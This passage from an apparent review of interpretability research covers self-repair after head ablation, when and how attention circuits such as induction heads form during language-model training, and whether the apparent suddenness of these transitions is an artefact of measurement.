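The evidence supports a narrower claim than Ahmad and colleagues make when they present the law as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. The main experiments cover one task and a single answer token. The directions tested had readable meanings, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general. Beyond a dose of −1, the response flattens out, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. Many zero ablations fall in this range, where the law gives no reliable prediction.

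They also state that their results don't rule out real switches elsewhere, meaning components that have no link to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Such a component would contradict their account. The law also doesn't replace the rescaling effect. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but they swapped one activation for another, which need not shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually does.

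Measurements in five models have now found counterparts to the cancelling component in McGrath and colleagues' algebra. In GPT-2 small, the backups that respond to the name movers seem to do so gradually.

### Ablating heads in a fine-tuned model

Self-repair complicates the comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning can change the amount of repair as well as the head. Ahmad and colleagues ran their true-or-false test on the base version of each of the four models, using statements that each version judged correctly. The main counterweights they followed responded in both versions, so instruction tuning did not create the compensation. In Gemma, all 11 directions that worked against the right verdict in both versions switched to supporting it at a large enough dose.

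However, the compensating directions restored more in the base models than in the tuned ones, as a share of the margin that the intervention destroyed: 22% to 27% against 9% to 10% in Qwen, 24% to 25% against 8% to 11% in Mistral, and 11% to 13% against 6% to 9% in Gemma. If that holds for attention heads, removing the same head would do proportionally less damage in a base model than in the tuned model even if the head's own job had not changed, and training would appear to have made the head more important. In Llama, two directions that had little influence on the verdict in the base model worked clearly against it after tuning, so training can also strengthen opposing directions.

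A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter. This applies to the emergent heads that Park and colleagues removed, since removing some of them did not lower their larger model's score. A rise in the score is also hard to interpret, because removing a head that acts as a counterweight can raise the logit of the right answer on a given token even if the head improves predictions overall, as L10H7 does.

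A large drop in performance can overstate a head's importance, since some of the damage may come from pushing the model outside its normal range of activations. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factors fixed. Ablating random heads from the same layers helps show how much damage the procedure itself causes, but this is a weak control because most random heads do little. Gong and colleagues used matched sets, which are a stricter control. For an emergent head, that would mean finding other heads whose removal disturbs the output equally, and checking whether removing the emergent head still harms reasoning more.

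Removing heads one at a time can miss a group that shares a function. In the true-or-false experiments, for example, some models had two core neurons. Changing only one left the other carrying part of the signal, and the later directions responded less than when the researchers changed both. Group ablation deals with this but moves the model further from its normal state. As the 144-head result shows, the damage from ablating a group can't be inferred from ablating its members individually, or even from ablating a smaller group within it.

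Conditional ablation could also help to decide whether an emergent head is new. If removing the heads that already do the job in the base model increases the candidate's effect, the candidate could already do some of the work before fine-tuning. The test can miss such a head. In GPT-2 small, L10H10's effect hardly changed when the name movers were removed, but the head was among the twelve strongest when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored its output to a corrupted run. Restoring a head's output in this way is therefore a useful second check.

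Both tests are easier on the names task than on long reasoning. The names task has one answer token and a known set of main heads, whereas a competition problem may take thousands of tokens and there is no agreed list of the heads that solve it. Repair also varies from one token to the next, and a benchmark score only records whether the final answer is right. Measuring the loss on each token of existing solutions would give many more data points per problem and show where in a solution the other heads make up for the missing one.

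## When heads appear in the training of language models

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can show that a head's role has changed, but not how quickly. To measure that, researchers run the same tests on a series of checkpoints. Most of this work is on pretraining, because several groups have published checkpoints from whole pretraining runs.

The most widely used checkpoints come from Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so from step 1,000 onwards neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. If a head lacks an ability at one of these checkpoints and has it at the next, the change took at most 1,000 steps, but it may have happened within ten steps or gradually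 over the whole thousand.

When checkpoints are far apart, that limit is not very informative. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. In OLMo 1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, the share of such heads rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in the sample. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, about half as many as in a full Pythia training run. Xu acknowledges that the underlying change could be sharper or smoother than it looks.

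### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with dozens of snapshots for many of them. They measured in-context learning, by which they mean how much better a model predicts when it has more text to go on. Their score is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. It was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.)

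Heads began to behave as induction heads in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. The loss averages over many thousands of tokens, so a visible bump means many predictions changed at about the same time. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes. For the larger models, the window was only 1% to 2% of training.

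During the window, the model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. It became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", which comes after two uses of "Mrs Dursley". An induction head would make this mistake because it would expect "Mrs" to be followed by "Dursley" again.

The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and a few small models trained on a different dataset showed the same pattern. But all the other models trained on the same tokens in the same order, so some of the similarity in their timing could come from the shared data.

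Olsson and colleagues rate the strength of their evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and that they account for most of it.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and analysis of mechanisms |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

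The causal evidence comes from ablations. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, which is the difference between the losses at positions 50 and 500. This difference can widen if ablating a head makes the model worse at ordinary prediction, because the model then has more to gain from a long context.

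The researchers did not run ablations on the full-scale models. The compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than the model, so a model with 1,000 times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times the compute. Rating the evidence for the second claim "medium" in large models seems generous, since other mechanisms could form in the same window. Olsson and colleagues also say that the claim is better supported for the window than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change later while the score stays at 0.4.

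Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found similar timing in Pythia. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers, the heads that copy the right name in the names task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at the same time as the ability to do the task or just before it. These results support the date of the transition but can't confirm that it was narrow, because only one Pythia checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

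### Syntax heads in BERT

BERT is an older kind of transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads specialise in grammatical relations, so one might attend from a verb to its object and another from a noun to its adjective. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from several random starting points and tracked how these heads formed. They treated the attention patterns as guesses about which words are grammatically linked, and measured how often the guesses were right.

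In every run, the score rose abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, which lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The model's accuracy jumped after that on BLiMP, a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones, so the heads formed before the grammatical ability appeared.

To test whether the ability depends on the heads, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

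$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it.

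When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the model's grammar never suddenly improved, and its loss stayed worse. Rewarding the attention helped early on but produced a worse model later. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps worked best. At step 100,000, this model was better than one trained normally, though the advantage faded in longer runs. The researchers think that syntax heads are a simple strategy that crowds out another useful one if the model learns it too early. In the model with the permanent penalty, they saw this other strategy as an earlier drop in the loss, at around step 6,000.

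An ablation at the end of training can't show whether a head was necessary for learning something. This experiment comes closer, but the penalty discourages every head from attending strongly between linked words, whatever the head is doing. The model may have failed at grammar because it couldn't easily move the relevant information, rather than because it lacked specialised heads. Chen and colleagues also found that, across ordinary runs from different random starting points, models with stronger syntactic attention did not have better abilities.

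### Different runs learn at different times

A single run can't show whether the timing of a jump is typical. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten Pythia runs with different random starting weights at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

In the main task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to give the next number. The researchers counted a run as successful if the right number was the model's top choice at the final checkpoint, then searched for the first checkpoint where this was true. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size.

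Next, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. For each head, they copied its attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Copying the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together recovered most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Two of the heads had attended almost evenly across the text in the earlier checkpoint. In the later one, one had the pattern of a previous-token head and the other had the pattern of a copying head, and the model needed both. The method also worked on three other tasks, including the names task.

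The earlier model could use the better patterns immediately, without further training. It could already copy the right token once its heads attended to the right places, so learning where to attend was the bottleneck. The size of the recovery is less certain, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt that they used to measure it. (They went on to study why such patterns are hard to learn, using synthetic tasks.)

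Tigges and colleagues followed single training runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that, above a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the names task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Baherwani and colleagues worked mostly below the size where the gains stop, so the two results are compatible. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common skills first and that timing depends on how often the training data require a skill, which is the same for every Pythia model. That could explain the similar average times but not the differences between runs of same-sized models.

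### The heads change after the ability has settled

The heads that perform a task may change after a model has learned it. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues found that head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as the days of the week, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as another head started. The model's overall method for the names task stayed the same throughout.

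Xu measured this turnover for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Xu scored each head's selectivity by comparing its attention to the position an induction head should read with its attention to other positions, and counted heads scoring at least 50 as part of the circuit. The first circuits appeared by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, which had no earlier checkpoint available. Of all the heads in either the first or the final circuit, the fraction in both was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

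These figures overstate the change in at least one case. OLMo's overlap is a third because its one early head stayed and two others joined it, making a final circuit of three heads. The other two models did lose important heads. In OLMoE, the scores of the two strongest induction heads in the first circuit fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

Some heads that lost the attention pattern still contributed to induction. In Pythia, zeroing the heads that later lost the pattern cut accuracy on synthetic induction prompts by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not reduce it at the end of training, when those heads had become attention sinks. One of OLMoE's two strongest early heads instead began attending to earlier copies of the current token, which is also a useful step in induction. Zeroing it at the end of training still reduced accuracy by 3.1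 points, much more than zeroing random heads from the same layer. Final accuracy on these prompts was only 4% to 5%, so this is a large share of the total, but such low accuracy also makes the measurement noisy. Each of the three models is a single training run, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in one Pythia 1B model and ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models. They used phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" even though "cabinet" is singular. At step 512, every model got fewer than 2% of the test pairs right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and it was still 91.7% at the end of training.

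Different heads carried the subject's number to the verb at different points in training. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 did nearly all of this at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important and remained so. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

The circuit also got smaller, though not steadily. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject's position they needed to control at least half of the model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia 1B, that took 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all of them among the earlier 42, but the number was back up to 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, the circuit suddenly grew again when the training loss spiked. By the end, they could build a Pythia 1B circuit from 18 neurons and one head. Swapping in its activations from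 the sentence with the other subject produced 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself.

This turnover complicates the search for new heads in fine-tuned models. A head that joins a circuit during fine-tuning may have done so because of the new training objective, or as part of turnover that would have happened anyway. Fine-tuning runs are short, and the turnover described here took billions of tokens, so ordinary turnover probably explains only some of the changes. One could check by continuing to pretrain the base model for the same number of steps and counting how many heads join and leave the circuit.

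### Attention patterns and function can come apart

Most of these studies date a head's appearance by its attention pattern. A second paper by Xu (2026), *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether the pattern and the function appear together. Xu took the heads that had a given role at the end of training, zeroed them as a group at earlier checkpoints, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

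At step 1,000 of OLMo 1B, after 2 billion tokens, the heads that later became attention sinks did not yet favour the first token. Their selectivity was 0.6, below the threshold of 30 for counting as a sink. But zeroing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than zeroing random heads did. At step 512 of Pythia 1B, by contrast, the heads that later became previous-token heads already strongly favoured the previous token, with a selectivity of 74. Zeroing them did not harm accuracy, and it improved the loss.

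Xu describes the OLMo case as function without form, but the result shows only that the heads were doing something useful. They may have had a different function and lost it when they became attention sinks. The standard deviations are also rough because they come from only five random groups, and in OLMo there was clear damage to accuracy but not to loss.

Xu has no explanation for the Pythia case, but a plausible one is that previous-token heads are most useful when there are induction heads to use their output. In Xu's measurements, Pythia 1B's top induction head was still far below the threshold at about 1 billion tokens, the point in training where this test was run, and reached it by 6 billion. If this explanation is right, the first half of a circuit can form some time before it improves any predictions.

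A head's output can also change before its attention pattern does. Xu's first paper used the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions along which a head's output varies between texts. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the ratio rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, well before its selectivity for induction passed 50. So the head had begun to specialise before the usual test could detect it. A high ratio does not mean that a head is useful, though. Pythia's previous-token heads had a ratio of 32 at step 512, when zeroing them did no harm.

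### Is the suddenness an artefact of measurement?

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abrupt improvements come from metrics with a threshold, such as accuracy, an objection that Chen and colleagues discuss in their BERT paper. Yao and colleagues' agreement test has this weakness because a model gets credit for a pair of sentences only if it prefers "is" after the singular subject and "are" after the plural one. Early in training the models always preferred the singular verb, which is right for half of the sentences but earns a score of zero. If the probability of "are" after plural subjects then rose gradually, accuracy could still jump as soon as it exceeded the probability of "is".

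This objection does not apply to Olsson and colleagues' evidence, because they calculated both the in-context learning score and the bump from the loss, which has no threshold. Chen and colleagues still found the jumps when they repeated their analysis with continuous metrics, and when they replaced training steps on the horizontal axis with other measures of progress, such as the size of the weights.

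Even a continuous measure can make a steady change look sudden. Suppose the right token starts with a probability of 0.1%, and its logit rises by 1 relative to all the other tokens every thousand steps. Its probability at successive checkpoints would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 2, 5, 13, 29, 52, 75 and 89%. This looks like a plateau followed by a sudden rise, although the logit rises steadily and the loss falls by nearly 1 nat per checkpoint from the start. Baherwani and colleagues plot probabilities, so this effect may explain some of the sharpness in their curves. It doesn't affect their patching result, because copying attention patterns raised the probability in a model whose weights had not changed.

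The same problem affects *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which describes a small model that learns to write words. Across five runs, several measures of its output shifted in the same period. The average length of its correct words, for example, rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The paper treats this agreement between continuous measures as evidence of a real transition. But the training loss stayed smooth, and writing a longer word requires getting several characters in a row right, so gradual progress on each character could produce the same rise in word length.

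How sudden a change looks also depends on how time is measured. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Pythia 1B's accuracy on grammar tests rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. That interval is only 1.3% of the full training run, but the amount of training data grew about thirtyfold over it. OLMo 1B's accuracy rose in stages, with changes at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. Its internal activations continued to change until 3 trillion tokens, long after its accuracy had mostly levelled off.

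The opposite error is also possible, because a smooth loss curve can hide jumps. If a model learns 500 skills at different times, and each lowers the average loss by 0.002 nats in a single step, the curve falls by a full nat without any visible drop. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by splitting the loss in two ways. They followed each token's loss separately, and they divided each change in that loss among different directions in which the weights had moved:

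$$\Delta L_t(x) \approx \sum_b \big(b \cdot g_t(x)\big)\,\big(b \cdot s_t\big)$$

Here $\Delta L_t(x)$ is the change in the loss on token $x$ between checkpoint $t$ and the next, $g_t(x)$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and $s_t$ is the change in the weights. For each direction $b$, the first factor is the slope of the loss on token $x$ along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. The researchers chose the directions in which the loss curves most sharply and added a correction for the curvature. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed at the same time along the same direction.

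The first test of the new method used a three-layer model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the tokens for which the model had to carry a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. With the new method, they made up 97% of one group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups for particular grammatical constructions, and these groups also had sudden changes that the ordinary loss curves did not show.

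Most of the evidence for how sudden the changes were comes from the plotted curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if it starts after the overall loss has flattened out, and 35.5% of their groups in the addition task qualified. But they define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a smooth curve has such a point. The 35.5% therefore measures how many groups changed late, not how many changed abruptly. Their method also needs very frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps in the addition task, which would be expensive for large models.

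### Timing inside fine-tuning runs

Most studies of fine-tuning save too few checkpoints to show whether heads form suddenly. The emergent heads that Park and colleagues found at their first checkpoint, step 100, might have crossed the cut-off in a single step or approached it gradually over all 100. Chhabra and colleagues first retraced their names circuit after a full pass through the training sentences. Both results show that the changes can be quick compared with pretraining, but neither shows a plateau followed by a jump.

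Dense sampling should be easier in fine-tuning than in pretraining because the runs are much shorter. One could save the weights after each of the first few hundred steps and score all the heads on a fixed set of prompts, without a cut-off. No published study appears to have done this for attention heads.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did measure a model after every step, but they were studying how it chooses between near-synonyms. They fine-tuned five models on ten sentences in which the right last word has a close competitor, such as "shame" and "guilt". The loss could fall steadily while the model still preferred the competitor. To track the choice, they used the score

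$$\Phi = (p_g - p_c)(1 - G^2) + \text{a term for all other words}$$

where $p_g$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities of the right word and its competitor, and $G$ is the similarity of their embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents the two words. For "longing" and "yearning", $G$ is 0.85, so only 28% of any gain in the right word's lead counts towards the score.

On some sentences, most of the change in $\Phi$ came in a single step. To test whether a sudden rearrangement of the embeddings caused these jumps, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which left the embeddings frozen. The jumps still occurred on several sentences, so they concluded that the discontinuity lies entirely in the softmax.

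The experiment rules out the embeddings as the cause, but the adapters still changed the model's layers, and a large change there in one step could also make the probabilities jump. The softmax explanation is plausible because a steady rise in a logit can make a probability climb steeply. If it is correct, a sudden change in a fine-tuned model's answers is weak evidence that a head or circuit has just formed.

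## Experiments on parts that must be learned together

Checkpoint studies show when a mechanism appears but not why it appears suddenly. One explanation is that a circuit helps the model only when several parts work at once. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. A previous-token head therefore gets little training signal while no later head uses its output, and an induction head gets little while the previous-token head is missing. Learning is slow until each part works well enough to make the others useful, and then they all improve quickly.

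To test this, researchers have to intervene during training. Olsson and colleagues did so by using smeared keys to build one part into the architecture. Later experiments supplied parts without changing the architecture, in models small enough to train many times.

### A loss stuck at a coin toss

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each input has two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture showing one of the two characters again. The model must give that character's label. There are 50 characters and five labels, and the labels are reshuffled for every sequence, so memorising which label goes with which character doesn't help. The model has to look the label up in the context, as an induction head does.

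Early in training, the loss settled near 0.69 and stayed there. This is log 2, the loss of a model that gives each of the two labels in the context a probability of one half. The model had learned to ignore the three absent labels but not to choose between the two present, so its accuracy was about 50%. Then the loss dropped suddenly to near zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. At the same time, the layer 2 heads began attending to the right label. The model also did well on characters and label pairs held out of training.

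### Clamping parts during training

Singh and colleagues separated the parts by clamping, which means holding chosen activations at the values a perfect component would produce throughout training while the rest of the model learns as usual. If the loss still plateaued and then dropped, the remaining parts must depend on one another, but if it fell smoothly from the start, they probably do not. The researchers kept only the strongest layer 2 head active and clamped different steps of the induction circuit.

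| What the researchers clamped | What the model still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop |
| Layer 1 attention to the previous token | Copying that token forward, matching, copying the label | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching, copying the label | Plateau, then a drop that took less than half as long |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying the label | Smooth |
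| Copying the label | The previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The previous-token step and copying the label | Matching | Close to smooth |

They concluded that three parts interact: layer 1 carries the previous token forward, layer 2 matches the query to the right position, and layer 2 copies the label found there to the output. Earlier explanations had focused on the first two because copying seemed easy. None of these runs left layer 1's part as the only one to learn, so the evidence that it is a single part is weaker than for the other two.

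Clamping also makes the task easier in ways unrelated to the missing part. The layer 1 clamp gives layer 2 the previous token separately from the current one, whereas a normal network adds them together. The clamp on copying rules out the absent labels, so the model starts roughly at the 50% plateau. The researchers tried to avoid this by copying weights from a finished network, but the speed of learning then depended heavily on whether the two networks had started from the same random weights, presumably because different networks store the same information along different directions.

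A method that takes less compute is to take checkpoints from a normal run and make one component in each work perfectly. When Singh and colleagues gave every checkpoint perfect matching, the ability to copy labels still seemed to form abruptly. When they clamped matching to be perfect from the start of training, copying formed smoothly. In a normal run, copying gets little training signal until matching works, so it improves late and fast. A part that appears suddenly across checkpoints may therefore be easy to learn but delayed by another part. Baherwani and colleagues' transfers of attention patterns between checkpoints can show which parts were missing, but not whether each would have been quick to learn if the others had been in place.

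An imperfect part can help too. The researchers clamped a layer 2 head to split its attention between the right and wrong labels, for example 70% to 30%. Learning was smoother the closer the pattern was to perfect, and the plateau returned when the split was equal. But when the head attended only to the wrong label, learning was smooth again, because the model learned to subtract that label from the two in the context. An existing part seems to help if it carries usable information, even if it attends to the wrong label.

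Clamping also showed which part causes a delay. Adding characters or labels made the plateau last longer. When the researchers clamped two parts and left the third to be learned, more characters slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. The effect of characters makes sense, since telling more of them apart requires more precise matching. The main results held across five random initialisations, although in some of them 15 labels took no longer to learn than 10.

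### Redundant induction heads

In the unclamped model, several of the eight layer 2 heads became induction heads. Removing the strongest, head 3, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any one of the others had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues left only one layer 2 head on, head 3 reached 98% accuracy and head 2 reached 75%. Together, the weaker heads did as well as head 3.

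The extra heads also sped up learning, even though the finished model hardly needed them. When the researchers allowed only one layer 2 head from the start, each of the eight could learn the task, but later than the full model did. The order in which the heads form doesn't simply reflect how fast each one learns alone. Head 1 formed second in the full model but was the third slowest by itself, so head 3 may have helped it. The researchers found mixed evidence that later heads specialise in the first head's mistakes.

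Ablations of emergent heads can also miss a head's role in training, because a head that can be removed from the finished model without damage may still have made the skill quicker to learn.

### Nested steps

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a network on a task it could solve either by memorising labels or by looking them up in the context. Each context had eight labelled items, with labels drawn from a set of 32, and each class of item kept the same label throughout training. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier.

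The training data determined which solution the model learned. The model relied more on the context when there were more classes, more variation within a class, or more examples of the query's class in the context. If some training sequences had no item of the query's class, the model always ended up memorising. When class frequencies were skewed like word frequencies, it memorised the common classes and looked up the rare ones in the context.

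Where the model learned to use the context, its accuracy first crept up as it learned to pick one of the eight labels present, which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then it jumped to nearly perfect, just as layer 1 began attending to the previous token and layer 2 to the right label. Reddy reproduced the jump in a simplified model with a loss of

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left[1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right],$$

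$$z = \xi\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = \xi\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled items and $L$ is the number of labels. The model learns three numbers. $\beta_1$ is how strongly layer 1 attends to the previous token, $\alpha$ is how strongly layer 2 matches the query, and $\xi$ is how strongly the classifier turns a retrieved label into a prediction. The right label's logit is $z$ higher than the logits of the other labels in the context, and $z'$ higher than the logits of labels absent from the context.

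All three numbers start at zero, so $y = 0$ and $z = 0$ whatever the value of $\xi$, and the model can't tell the labels in the context apart. Raising $\xi$ can still increase $z'$ and rule out the absent labels. With $N = 8$ and $L = 32$, this lowers the loss from log 32 (3.47) towards log 8 (2.08). As $\xi$ grows, a small rise in $\alpha$ increases $z$ by more, and once $\alpha$ is above zero, raising $\beta_1$ also helps. Because the softmax steps are nested, these improvements compound and the loss drops suddenly, which Reddy calls a cliff.

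The explanation implies that the slow stage is useful, and Reddy tested this by removing it. Reddy used as many labels as items, with each label appearing once in every context, so guessing among the labels present did not help. Only two of six runs then learned to use the context, and the other four settled on a worse solution. Reddy suggests that the slow stage may be unnecessary in language models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, because the output step could be in place from the start.

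### Which part forms first

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar order from the training process itself. They proved that when a simplified two-layer transformer starts from zero weights, training can move the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model. In their experiments, the weights grew large along only three of these directions, which correspond to Reddy's three numbers. Training along those three alone gave almost the same curves.

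The researchers proved that when only these three parts can change, the output step forms first, then the matching step, and the previous-token step last. Untrained attention averages everything in the context, including the right label, so the output step gets a weak but useful signal immediately. The matching step relies on an even weaker signal from the untrained first layer. Once both are in place, the previous-token step has a strong signal and forms quickly. The total time grows with the square of the number of labelled items. The proof assumes that the query always matches the last item.

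In these models, an incomplete circuit still gets some training signal. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proves that this signal is absent in tasks where only the full set of parts helps. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1, a predictor that misses any one of those bits can do no better than chance and has no gradient leading it away from chance. The plateaus in the induction experiments are shorter than this result would imply because the model can first improve by guessing among the labels present.

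The predicted order does not match what Xu found in Pythia 1B, where previous-token heads had specialised by step 512, well before the induction heads. Previous-token heads may have other uses in ordinary text, or the simplified model may omit something that affects the order.

### Three transitions, three circuits

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a setup in which the model cannot copy the answer from the context because it does not appear there. Three tasks assign different labels to the same 64 classes of item. Each context shows four items labelled according to one task, and the model must label a new item by the same task. It has to remember all three sets of labels and work out from the examples which one applies.

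A transformer with two layers of one head each learned this in three jumps, with plateaus between them:

| Accuracy | Layer 1 attends mainly to | Layer 2 attends mainly to | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The query | The query | Memory only, so it guesses among the tasks |
| About 75% | The labels in the context | The query | Memory and the set of labels shown |
| 100% | From each label to its item | The labels, now joined to their items | The full examples |

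In the middle stage, the model uses a strategy that doesn't require knowing which item goes with which label. Suppose there are two tasks, every class has its own label, and the query's label is 3 under one task and 7 under the other. If 7 appears in the context, it must belong to another item, so the answer is 3. With $K$ classes and four examples, this determines the answer in $4/(K-1)$ of cases, and the model guesses between the two labels in the rest. The expected accuracy is 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues restricted models to this circuit and found that their accuracy closely matched the prediction.

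The formula also explains why some runs skip a stage. With 128 or 256 classes, the middle strategy is hardly better than guessing, and the model went straight from the first circuit to the third. With only one task, there was a single jump. So the number of jumps depends partly on which partial solutions the data make worthwhile.

Using two heads per layer made the accuracy curve much smoother. One head kept relying on memory while the other developed the full circuit, first forming something like the middle circuit. The attention measures still changed sharply, so using several heads can also produce a smooth performance curve that hides the formation of a circuit. The researchers also looked for the final circuit in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, using film reviews. Labels attended to their reviews more in the early layers, and the query attended to labels more in the later ones. This pattern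 resembles the one in the small model, but the evidence comes from averages over all the heads in a trained network, with no ablations.

### Strategies that share parts and compete

The new circuits described so far are lasting improvements, but in some models the ability to use the context appears and then fades. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced this in a two-layer transformer without MLPs (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). They used 12,800 character classes with fixed labels, and each context included an example of the query's class.

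Suppose that training always gives character X the label 24 and character Y the label 25. The researchers tested the model on a context that swapped these labels, and asked for X's label. Early in training, the model answered 25, following the context. Later it answered 24. This later strategy uses both memory and the context: the model remembers which label belongs to X, finds that label in the context and copies it. It works only if the right label appears somewhere in the context, though the label can be beside any character.

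Both strategies use the same layer 2 heads, which attend to a label and copy it. They differ in layer 1, where the heads first attend from each label to the character before it and later from each label to itself. When the researchers put the final layer 2 weights into earlier checkpoints, the models' behaviour barely changed at any point after the initial plateau. When they froze layer 1 at a given checkpoint, the strategy stopped changing. The layer 2 heads had switched strategies with little change in their own weights.

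Sharing these heads helps the temporary strategy form. On data that only the temporary strategy can solve, a model trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau, while a model given layer 2 from the end of a normal run learned quickly. Those weights might have kept traces of the temporary strategy, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with layer 2 from models trained on data that only the lasting strategy can solve. This also sped up learning if those models had trained on between about 10 and 32 million sequences. Weights from earlier in training were not yet useful, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

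The strategies also compete, because a layer 1 head can't put most of its attention on two places at once. Once the lasting strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies did not make the temporary one appear. The researchers call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

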